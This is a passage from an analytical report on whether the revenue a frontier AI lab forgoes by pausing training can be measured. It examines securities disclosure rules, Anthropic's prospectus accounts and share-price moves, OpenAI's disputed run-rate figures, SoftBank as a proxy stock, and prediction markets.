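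The Supreme Court unanimously rejected Moab's theory. Under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, investors cannot sue over a pure omission, even if another rule required the company to disclose the omitted fact. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. A listed lab that delays its next model and says nothing has at most committed a pure omission. If it tells investors that the model is on schedule while training is on hold, it has made a false statement, and if it boasts about the model's progress without mentioning the hold, it has probably told a half-truth.

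The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out a known trend. Investors can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement for a public share sale, which consists mainly of the prospectus, leaves out a material fact that it had to include. They don't need to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic had already decided on its delay when it filed its prospectus, so this stricter law applied. That may be why the prospectus mentioned the delay. A lab that made the same decision a month after listing would face less legal risk if it said nothing.

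### Anthropic's accounts

For most of 2026, outsiders had only leaks about Anthropic's finances. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, it gave no financial figures. The suspension of Fable 5 came less than two weeks later, and Anthropic didn't publish its accounts until 26 October.

The leaks were fairly accurate. *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's reconstruction from public reports, gave first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and operating profit of $559 million. Anthropic's actual revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.56 billion in the second, when its operating profit was $974 million.

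Counterfactual revenue is hard to measure, even with a company's own numbers. Anthropic probably made the projection before the Fable 5 suspension, so an outsider might have used it to estimate what Anthropic would have earned without the suspension. But actual revenue was $660 million higher than the projection, so this method would imply that losing its best public model for 19 days increased Anthropic's revenue.

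Anthropic's filing of 26 October left blank its third-quarter revenue and the total of its computing commitments, as Tom's Hardware noted. Anthropic supplied both in an amendment on 2 November, which The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* summarised. The 2026 results below, in billions of dollars, combine the two filings. The split of computing costs between the first two quarters is calculated from Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing.

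| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 | −1.7 |
| April–June | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 | +1.0 |
| July–September | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.6 |

According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it used $5 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation programme. Neither expense was related to a pause.

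Short-term contracts could even let a pause improve a lab's reported results. Most of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed, but a lab that delays a training run can let some short-term capacity lapse. If Anthropic bought a tenth less of it for one quarter, it would save about $500 million, nearly enough to erase an operating loss as large as the third quarter's. An investor who saw only the accounts might conclude that management had become more efficient.

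Anthropic's accounts only partly separate training from inference. The cost of serving paying customers has its own line, but training costs share a line with other research and internal use. Safety spending has no separate line either. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that the draft prospectus described safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as uncertain but did not disclose its cost.

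### What Anthropic owes whether it trains or not

The prospectus discloses much more about the computing that Anthropic would have to pay for during a pause. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal summary that puts the contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft at about $252 billion, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage".

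The total in the November amendment was $895.4 billion. In a later version it was $900.9 billion, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These totals include contracts that Anthropic can leave, such as the one with SpaceXAI. The earlier finding that about 80% of planned spending was locked in may not hold for these totals, because it comes from a confidential draft that listed $518 billion, and IBTimes UK warns that the estimates made at different times have different bases.

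About $69.8 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, or about $8 billion every six weeks if spread evenly. Anthropic would still owe this money if it paused training. But most of the computing would still serve customers or support other research, so the $8 billion does not measure the cost of a six-week delay.

Fixed costs also make a long pause riskier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic warned investors that much of its revenue depends on usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. Anthropic has more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a six-week delay would not endanger it, but a year-long pause might endanger a lab whose commitments kept growing.

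### How the prospectus treats delay

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages it filed in October to risk factors, but the length is weak evidence of its willingness to pause. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A long list protects the company from later lawsuits.

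Anthropic told investors that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release and might judge wrongly, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. It also warned that it might be unable to train competitive models if it failed to direct its computing effectively, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These warnings would apply whether an investor later lost money on a delayed model or on one released too soon.

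Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does. Yet Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own in the same document. The delay is compatible with his reading if Anthropic sees it as time to prepare one model safely rather than as a policy of going slower. In that case, investors had little reason to expect further delays, and the company had not committed itself either way.

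The disclosure gave the length of the delay but not its financial cost. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it was considering changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing AI risks, that would require people to review some research and development decisions. Such reviews could also slow the company down, and an outsider would find the cost just as hard to estimate.

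### After the announcement

Anthropic does not seem to have followed its 30 November announcement with a regulatory filing or a revised forecast. Mathur describes a blog post and mentions neither, and Anthropic had several good reasons not to issue them. It had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, and delaying a training run does not by itself require a current report. It may also have had no public forecast to revise, since US companies seldom put revenue forecasts in a prospectus. Newly listed companies also tend to avoid saying anything that isn't in the prospectus for the first 25 days, while dealers must still supply it to buyers.

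This silence is weak evidence about the size of the loss. Anthropic would also have stayed silent if it had expected the delay to cost it nothing. Or it could have expected to lose several billion dollars in 2027 and decided that the prospectus had already given investors enough warning.

The first regular report that could cover the delay is the annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. Management will then have to decide whether the delay is a known uncertainty that is reasonably likely to affect revenue materially. If a model takes six months from the start of training to launch, as in the earlier example, a run due to begin in late November would have led to a launch by late May. The accounts for April to June 2027, due in August, would be the first to reflect any lost sales.

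Outsiders may eventually see fewer of these reports. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would propose letting them choose. Quarterly reporting remains mandatory unless the commission adopts a final rule changing it.

Half-yearly reports would make a pause harder to spot. In the example of a late launch, an analyst who knew about the delay could use quarterly reports to ask why growth was only 8% in the quarter when the new model should have gone on sale. A half-yearly report would show only the 21% growth on the previous half-year. Growth would have been 27% without the delay, but nothing in the report would indicate that 21% was low.

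### Why the accounts have no line for forgone revenue

A company's accounts record revenue when it delivers something to a customer. If a model doesn't exist yet, there is no delivery, invoice or contract to record. An auditor checks whether the recorded sales happened, not whether the company could have sold more.

A delay usually doesn't show up on the balance sheet either. US accounting rules require companies to record most research and development as an expense immediately, so a lab that abandons a half-trained model has already expensed the computing in earlier quarters and generally has no asset to write down. A company that abandoned a half-built factory, by contrast, would probably have to record a loss.

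Companies estimate lost sales when someone might compensate them. A manufacturer claims lost profit from its insurer after a fire, and Anthropic's executives estimated lost business when they asked a court to block the Pentagon's measures. Nobody compensates a lab for pausing voluntarily, so it has less reason to estimate its lost sales, let alone publish the estimate.

A lab could choose to disclose how much revenue it expects to lose from a pause, as CVS did before it stopped selling cigarettes. Before the pause, the lab would publish its planned launch date and a revenue forecast, then a second forecast based on the new date. The difference would be its estimate of forgone revenue. Outsiders could later compare the second forecast with actual sales to judge the lab's forecasting, but they could never check the first because the product would not have launched on the original date.

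According to Mint, Anthropic told investors that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including AI labs that used Claude for distillation. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue. The 2 November amendment did not include the figure, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) called distillation an open question at the time. The estimate gives outsiders a starting point for calculating the lost revenue if Anthropic ever shuts those customers out, and it shows that a company can publish an uncertain number as a range.

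The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies some protection when they publish forecasts. Investors generally cannot win a lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false. The protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic would have taken a bigger legal risk by estimating the cost of its delay in the prospectus than by doing so now.

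The protection only partly covers statements about forgone revenue. "The delay will reduce next year's sales by $2 billion to $5 billion" is a forecast, but "The delay cost us $1 billion last quarter" describes the past, so it may fall outside the protection. Courts would probably treat the second statement as an opinion. An opinion can be misleading if the company hides facts that undermine it, but not merely because it turns out to be wrong. SEC staff would probably also object if a lab added that $1 billion to its adjusted results, since they discouraged companies from adding back lost sales during the Covid-19 pandemic.

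A lab also has commercial reasons not to publish an estimate of a pause's cost. The estimate would reveal its release schedule and sales expectations to rivals. It would also upset shareholders if it were large, or weaken the lab's claim to have made a sacrifice if it were small. After the lab had published one estimate, analysts would ask for another at the next pause.

If a listed lab did publish what a pause cost it, outsiders would have more reason to believe the figure than one from a private lab. A listed lab could not safely tell governments that the pause had cost billions and investors that the cost was trivial, because investors could sue over whichever statement was misleading. A private lab can give different audiences different impressions with less risk, since few of its investors can sell their shares freely and they may never compare what they were told.

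### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

OpenAI's revenue figures in autumn 2026 show how little outsiders can rely on numbers from a private lab. In late September, press reports put its run-rate revenue near $70 billion. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September.

Most of the gap seems to come from the two companies counting revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales of its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, whereas OpenAI leaves out sales through other companies' clouds. According to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, investors comparing the two companies "grossed up" OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's basis and got $40 billion in August. OpenAI then told investors that revenue had grown by 70%. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate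 gap* (2026) explains that investors applied this growth to the $40 billion and got roughly $70 billion.

If the 70% growth rate referred to OpenAI's own narrower measure, reaching $50 billion means starting from about $29 billion. Converting $29 billion to Anthropic's basis gave $40 billion, so the same conversion would turn $50 billion into $68 billion. Both figures could therefore describe the same business. This requires that the growth rate and the August estimate had the same starting date, and that the cloud partners' sales grew as fast as OpenAI's own. OpenAI declined to comment, so nobody outside can confirm either condition.

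OpenAI's revenue did not fall by $20 billion during the autumn. Its figure for the end of November, apparently calculated on its own basis, was again $50 billion, so run-rate revenue was flat for two months. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, explains that the measure adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Business Today compares OpenAI's figure with the $65 billion that Anthropic reported for July, which overstates Anthropic's lead because Anthropic's figure includes partners' sales.

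A listed company could not have caused quite this confusion. Regulation FD would have barred it from giving a material growth rate to selected investors without also publishing it, unless those investors had agreed to keep it confidential. Under SEC guidance, companies that publish measures such as run-rate revenue should also define them and explain how they calculate them. Run-rate revenue would still be unaudited, but outsiders could check it against the next quarterly accounts.

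### Did the pauses cause the stall?

The people who spoke to the Journal blamed the stall largely on GPT-6.2, which customers liked less than GPT-6. They did not mention OpenAI's training halts in August and September or the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

One of them said November's figure was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a repost from a market blog that is harsh about OpenAI, says the company expected in October to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year. The two targets are closely consistent, since steady growth from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would have reached about $62.6 billion by the end of November.

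If the gap grew steadily over two months from nothing to $12.5 billion a year, it averaged about $6 billion a year, which amounts to about $1 billion in revenue over that period. That is a rough ceiling on what the pauses had cost OpenAI relative to such a plan by the end of November, since it assumes they explained the whole gap.

But OpenAI's plan doesn't show how the company would have done without the pauses. By October it had stopped training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so a target set that month should already have allowed for the expected damage. A company can meet such a target after an expensive pause, or miss it for reasons unrelated to safety.

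The pauses may still have contributed indirectly, since the August hold affected a training run for Astra's successors, and GPT-6.2 might have been better with more training time. But competition is at least as good an explanation. Freedom Bunker cites OpenRouter data showing that OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, climbed to nearly 60% after GPT-6 launched and then fell back to the mid-30s. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after GPT-6. Separating these causes would require OpenAI's training plans and its tests of GPT-6.2 at different stages, and OpenAI would not have to publish either even if it were listed.

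### Labs inside larger companies

Some frontier labs belong to listed companies but reveal less about their finances than Anthropic does. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Meta's AI lab is part of Meta, and SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Each parent publishes accounts for the whole group and for a few large divisions. A parent doesn't have to publish separate accounts for its lab unless management runs the lab as its own division and it is large enough.

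A company's size also affects what counts as material. If a delay cost Anthropic $1 billion in a quarter, that would be about 6% of its third-quarter revenue. Alphabet takes in more than $100 billion a quarter, mostly from advertising and cloud services, so the same loss would be less than 1% of its revenue. Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably consider the loss immaterial even if Google DeepMind's management regarded it as a disaster.

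Much of what listed labs produce has no separate price. A better Gemini model may bring in subscriptions, but it may also keep people using Google Search, which earns its revenue from advertising. If Google delayed the model, even its own analysts would struggle to estimate how much advertising revenue it had lost. So outsiders may find it harder to estimate the cost of a training pause at a listed lab than at OpenAI, whose investors at least leak figures for a single AI business.

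### When a supplier's filing exposes a private lab

A private lab's contracts can become public through its listed partners. Months before Anthropic published its prospectus, SpaceX disclosed in its own prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at two data-centre clusters until May 2029. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that Anthropic's larger contracts with Google and Amazon were less visible because those suppliers reported them only within much bigger totals. How much outsiders learn about a private lab therefore depends partly on the size of its contract relative to the supplier's other business.

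The disclosed figure also went out of date quickly. Anthropic and SpaceXAI amended their agreements several times between May and October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that the price was about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity by the time of Anthropic's own filing.

Investors' accounts can also reveal a private lab's losses. Microsoft reported that its share of OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion from July to September 2025. Since Microsoft owned roughly a quarter of OpenAI, analysts could estimate that OpenAI had lost around $12 billion in those three months, a figure OpenAI had not published.

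These filings would help outsiders notice a pause only if the pause changed what the lab paid or lost. If a lab cancelled a contract worth several billion dollars a month, its supplier might have to report the cancellation within days. But Anthropic owes SpaceXAI its monthly fee even if the chips sit unused, so a six-week delay would not change SpaceX's revenue from the contract.

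## Do share prices and valuations show the forgone revenue?

A frontier lab's share price should reflect the profit it forgoes by pausing training, but other news moves the price so much that outsiders can't pick out a loss of even $5 billion. A company's accounts leave out revenue it never earned, but its share price depends on the profits investors expect, including those from models it hasn't trained yet. If investors learn that a lab has put off its next model and think this will cost it $5 billion in profit, its market value should fall by about $5 billion the same day, long before it loses any sales. If nothing else moved the price, an outsider could estimate the cost from that fall without seeing the lab's launch schedule or forecasts.

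### How an event study works

Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They first estimate how the share would have moved that day without the news, then subtract this from how it actually moved:

abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from earlier trading. MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), a standard guide to the method, gives the 120 trading days before the event as an example.

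Suppose a listed lab has an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.5. On the day it announces a pause, the market rises 1%, so the lab's shares should rise 1.55%. They fall 2% instead, an abnormal return of −3.55%. If the lab was worth $100 billion the evening before, the estimated effect of the pause on its value is −$3.55 billion.

Researchers then check whether a move of that size is unusual for the share. If its abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 3.55% would rarely happen by chance. If the standard deviation is 5%, moves at least that large, up or down, happen on almost half of all days.

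The method assumes that the news was a surprise, since investors who already expected the pause would have sold earlier. It also assumes that no other important news about the company came out that day, because the formula subtracts only the market's movement and the rest is counted as the effect of the pause. Researchers usually deal with unrelated news by averaging over many events, so that good and bad surprises roughly cancel out, but they can't do that with a single pause.

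### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

On the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to Ortutay's Associated Press report. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, cites an Investing.com estimate that the rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, bringing it to nearly $1.42 trillion. The company was therefore worth about $1.23 trillion the evening before.

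The dollar gain depends on which shares one counts. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion at the first-day closing price of $97.17 a share, a figure that apparently includes employees' stock options and restricted shares. With that larger share count, the gain on 30 November was about $260 billion.

To turn the 15.9% into an abnormal return, an analyst would need Anthropic's alpha and beta, but 30 November was only the seventh day on which the shares had traded. The six earlier days give contradictory evidence about beta:

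- On 19 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq, two indices of US shares, both fell more than 2%, while Anthropic closed 17% above its offer price.
- On 23 November the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 made their biggest gains since April 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Anthropic missed out on the rally, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported, and fell below its offer price the next day.
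- On 27 November the Nasdaq rose 2.31% and Anthropic rose 10.98%, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 27* (2026).

An analyst who looked only at 27 November would estimate a beta of almost 5, while one who looked only at 19 November would conclude that Anthropic rises when the market falls. The analyst could simply assume a beta. Expansión's *Wall Street rebota con Anthropic y Nvidia, pero cierra noviembre en rojo* (2026) gives the Nasdaq's rise on 30 November as 1.45%. With an alpha of zero, the results are:

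| Assumed beta | Expected return | Abnormal return | Abnormal gain in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 14.4% | $177 billion |
| 2 | 2.9% | 13.0% | $159 billion |
| 4.75, as on 27 November | 6.9% | 9.0% | $110 billion |

Most of the rise in Anthropic's value was much more likely caused by things other than its six-week delay of a training run. Taken literally, even the last row would mean that the delay made Anthropic $110 billion more valuable, which is about three times its revenue over the 12 months to September.

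Anthropic won't have 120 days of trading history until about mid-May 2027. If it extends the delay in January, analysts will have fewer than 50 days of trading data from which to estimate its beta.

### The other news that day

AI shares were recovering from a sell-off. Alphabet rose more than 7%, and Broadcom, CoreWeave and Nebius also gained. Reuters' market report, which The Straits Times published as *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*, noted that Anthropic's shares had passed $100 but did not mention the delay. The formula corrects for movements in the whole market, but not for those specific to AI shares. Using Alphabet's 7% as a rough guide to how AI shares moved would leave Anthropic with an unexplained gain of about 9%.

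Anthropic also joined the MSCI Global Standard Indexes at the close of trading, so funds that copy those indices had to buy its shares. MSCI had already confirmed the date when Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reported on Anthropic's first day of trading, so other investors had more than a week to buy first and sell to the funds later. Joining an index doesn't reliably raise a share price. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

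Investors also had an encouraging estimate from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, that Anthropic's run-rate revenue could reach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. If investors had been expecting $85 billion and believed Pu, the estimate alone could have justified a rise of about 5% in the share price. MarketBeat's automated alert listed Pu's estimate and the MSCI purchases as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news.

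Finally, investors were expecting an announcement from Anthropic about encryption. CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High* reports that the company released four papers on 30 November describing theoretical attacks on two widely used cryptographic algorithms. On 3 December, Anthropic and seven other technology companies urged organisations to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's shares rose 8.3% that day, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), and three cybersecurity companies each gained about 13%. Nasdaq announced on the same day that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100, so the encryption news doesn't explain the whole rise. But it seems to have mattered to investors, and some may have been buying in anticipation on 30 November.

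News other than the delay probably caused most of the rise after the market opened. An Austrian website listed the Financial Times' *Anthropic delays next model launch to improve safety* (2026) at 15:09 (9:09am in New York), 21 minutes before the opening. Anthropic opened at $96.71, a third of the way to its closing price, and was up 12% by 1:22pm in New York, according to the time stamp on Benzinga's *Anthropic Rallies 12%, Alphabet Jumps 6% as AI Rebound Rolls On* (2026). Traders who knew about the delay before the opening had little reason to wait until the afternoon to react, though some may have needed time to digest Amodei's essay of more than 4,000 words.

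The delay was only partly news, since Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned one of more than a month. That was the main disclosure, and it came more than three weeks before Anthropic had a share price. Anyone who bought shares at $83 could have taken it into account, so an event study of 30 November could measure only the cost of any additional delay.

*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German market report, suggests that investors may expect a company that puts safety before speed to fare better with regulators, but says outsiders can't tell which factor drove the price. The rise shows at most that investors expected any loss from the delay to be smaller than the gains from everything else.

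### How large would a loss have to be?

A loss of $5 billion would be about 0.4% of $1.23 trillion, or 37 cents on a $91.88 share. Anthropic's shares moved by 11%, 16% and 8% on three days in their first two weeks.

Researchers usually treat an abnormal return as significant if it is at least 1.96 times the standard deviation on ordinary days. If Anthropic's standard deviation is 5%, which is a guess based on those first two weeks, the smallest significant fall is 9.8%, or about $120 billion. A $5 billion loss is less than a twentieth of that.

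The shares will probably become less volatile as investors get to know the company, but the typical loss from one pause would still not stand out. The table shows the smallest loss that would stand out on a single day at different levels of volatility. The last column shows how many similar pauses researchers would have to average before a typical loss of $5 billion became statistically significant. Halving the random noise takes four times as many pauses.

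| Standard deviation of daily abnormal returns | Smallest loss that stands out | Pauses needed to detect a $5 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 billion | About 580 |
| 2% | $48 billion | About 93 |
| 1% | $24 billion | About 23 |

The true loss might be larger than $5 billion. In the earlier example of a late launch, a lab about Anthropic's size had revenue that stayed 5.6% lower than it would have been without the delay. If investors expected that gap to last forever and profits to shrink in proportion, they would value the company 5.6% lower, a drop of about $69 billion for Anthropic. That is still well below $120 billion, so even a permanent loss of this size could go unnoticed among the share's ordinary movements.

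Measuring the price change over a longer period would give investors more time to work out what the delay means, but the change would also reflect more unrelated news. Random movements over ten trading days are about 3.2 times as large as over one day, so the smallest detectable loss would rise from $120 billion to about $380 billion.

### SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI

OpenAI has no share price, so investors watch proxy stocks, which are shares in listed companies whose fortunes depend partly on OpenAI's. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI-Linked Stocks Slump On Report of Startup Missing Targets* names Nvidia, SoftBank, Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and AMD as the main ones. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, is probably the closest proxy, since it expected to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October 2026.

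Monday 14 September was the first trading day after Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman agreed. SoftBank's shares closed 10.7% lower, at 5,839 yen, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*. The day's lowest price in the article was about 13% below the previous close, not the 14% in the headline.

It is tempting to take this fall as the market's estimate of what slower development would cost OpenAI. SoftBank's other bad days in 2026 make this hard to believe:

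| Date | News about OpenAI | SoftBank's largest fall during the day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | It had missed targets for sales and new users | 11% |
| 26 June | It might delay its stock-market listing | 13% |
| 14 September | Altman backed slower development; investors also feared a delayed listing | 13% |
| 4 December | Its sales were well below its internal plan | 10% |

The June fall is the most useful comparison. Prokerala's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) attributed it to the possible delay of OpenAI's listing, without any talk of slower development. Mint reported that investors were also worried about a delayed listing in September. If that worry alone could cause a 13% fall in June, Altman's support for slower development may have added little to the fall in September.

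A delayed listing can hurt SoftBank even if OpenAI's value stays the same, because SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash. Prokerala also explains that SoftBank's shares have traditionally traded for less than the value of what it owns, and that investors hoped a public price for OpenAI would narrow this gap.

A rough calculation also suggests that SoftBank's fall reflected more than a drop in OpenAI's value. In November 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts quoted in The Business Times' *SoftBank’s 40% slide since October underscores mounting worry* estimated that the OpenAI stake would make up just over 20% of SoftBank's net assets if OpenAI was worth $500 billion. At that share, OpenAI would have to lose about half its value to reduce SoftBank's by 10%. The stake was probably a larger share by September 2026, but even at 40%, OpenAI would have had to lose more than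 a quarter of its value over a weekend to explain SoftBank's 10.7% fall. That month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*, OpenAI was looking for new investment at a valuation of more than $1.2 trillion.

SoftBank's own debts probably explain some of the difference, because a company that borrows heavily against one investment becomes riskier whenever that investment looks less certain. SoftBank was planning to sell bonds worth $6.5 billion to the public and had arranged a loan linked to its OpenAI stake. The day after the fall, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* that the loan had grown to $11.87 billion from a target of $10 billion.

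The size of the fall in SoftBank's shares on 4 December depends heavily on the starting point. The shares rose about 15% in the morning, to 3,925 yen, then dropped after the Wall Street Journal reported on OpenAI's sales. *SoftBank Aktie*, a German market report, gives a closing price of 3,290 yen, which was 3.5% below the previous day's close but 16% below the morning's high. A second report from the same website, also titled *SoftBank Aktie*, mentions that other sources gave much larger losses for the day. It cites Reuters as calling the move the share's most violent one-day reversal since March 2000.

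OpenAI did not announce a pause on any of these four days. Mint called the September fall SoftBank's steepest since late June, so the shares did not fall as far on any day in August, when OpenAI disclosed its two-week halt. This rules out a dramatic fall but not one of, say, 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from SoftBank's normal movements.

OpenAI's September halt would be even harder to study. OpenAI disclosed the restart about three weeks after it happened, so investors could not have reacted on the day itself. A researcher would have to use the dates when outsiders learned of the halt and the restart, and OpenAI announced the restart together with news about its security.

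The other proxies are even less suitable. CoreWeave and Oracle rent computing to AI companies, and AMD sells chips. Shares in all three fell only about 3% before US trading opened on 28 April, while SoftBank's fell as much as 11% that day. If OpenAI paused training but kept paying for the computing it had booked, these suppliers would lose nothing in the short term, no matter how much revenue OpenAI gave up. Their shares would fall mainly if investors expected OpenAI to order less in future.

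### Funding rounds, private sales and prediction markets

A private lab gets its own valuation when it raises money. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI was working on a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having earlier hoped for $1.4 trillion. The $150 billion difference could include the cost of OpenAI's pauses. It could also reflect the weak reception of GPT-6.2, two months of flat revenue, the fall in AI shares or Anthropic's listing. OpenAI's valuation has no daily history to help separate these causes.

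These valuations also change slowly and in round numbers. Between 14 September and 3 December, SoftBank's shares fell about 42%, while the valuation OpenAI was seeking fell about 11%. If negotiators round to the nearest $50 billion, a $5 billion loss from a pause would usually leave the valuation unchanged.

The headline figure isn't quite what the company is worth either, because it is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. New investors often get rights that other shareholders lack, such as getting their money back first if the company does badly, so their shares are worth more. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, found that the reported valuations of 135 US start-ups, all above $1 billion, were on average 48% above fair value. A lab that had lost value because of a pause could keep its headline valuation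 unchanged by offering investors better protection.

Private share sales, in which employees or early investors sell their shares, can happen between funding rounds, so they provide more frequent prices. But the sales are small, the buyers often know little about the company's finances, and a seller who needs cash may accept a low offer. Estimates based on so little information can also change abruptly for reasons unrelated to a pause, as some investors' estimates of Anthropic's value did in October 2026.

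Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, avoid some of these problems because a bet can be about one specific question. A market on whether OpenAI will release a new model by the end of March would show how a pause changed the expected launch date, which is one of the inputs outsiders lack. But nobody can settle a bet on how much a lab would have earned without a pause, because those earnings can't be observed.

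Conditional bets come closer to measuring the forgone revenue. Suppose a lab is about to decide whether to pause, and traders bet on its revenue next year in two separate markets. Bets in the first market are refunded unless the lab pauses, and bets in the second are refunded if it does. If traders predict revenue of $95 billion in the first market and $100 billion in the second, they seem to think the pause would reduce revenue by $5 billion. They make both predictions before the decision, so the difference is a direct estimate of forgone revenue.

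The estimate could still be wrong. A lab is more likely to pause if its next model is in trouble, and a troubled model would earn less anyway. Traders would therefore predict lower revenue in the first market, and the $5 billion would include the effect of the trouble as well as the effect of the pause. Such markets would also need enough traders who know something about the lab's plans, but the lab would probably forbid its employees, who know the most, to bet.

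### What else a price change contains

Even if a lab's pause announcement came as a complete surprise on a day without other news, the change in its share price would reflect both the cost of the pause and whatever else investors learned from the announcement.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion announces a pause that would cost it $5 billion if completed and nothing if abandoned immediately. Investors think there is a 60% chance that the lab will complete the pause and a 40% chance that it will abandon it immediately. The expected cost is $3 billion, so the fall in the lab's valuation already understates the $5 billion that a sincere lab will lose.

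The announcement also leads investors to raise the probability of a law slowing down all labs from 20% to 25%. If the law would be worth $100 billion to this lab because it protects the lab's lead, the higher probability adds $5 billion to the lab's value. The pause itself costs $3 billion, so the lab's shares rise by $2 billion overall. If the law would instead cost the lab $100 billion, its value falls by $8 billion. The same pause can therefore raise or lower the share price, because a small change in the probability of a law with such large effects can outweigh the cost of pausing for a few weeks.

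Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. In the same essay, he proposed a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. An investor who expected Anthropic's rivals to face the same limits soon would worry less about the delay.

The announcement of a pause may also change investors' view of the next model. They may conclude that it is more dangerous than they thought and expect lawsuits and stricter rules, or that it is more powerful and expect higher sales once the lab releases it. Neither effect is part of the cost of waiting.

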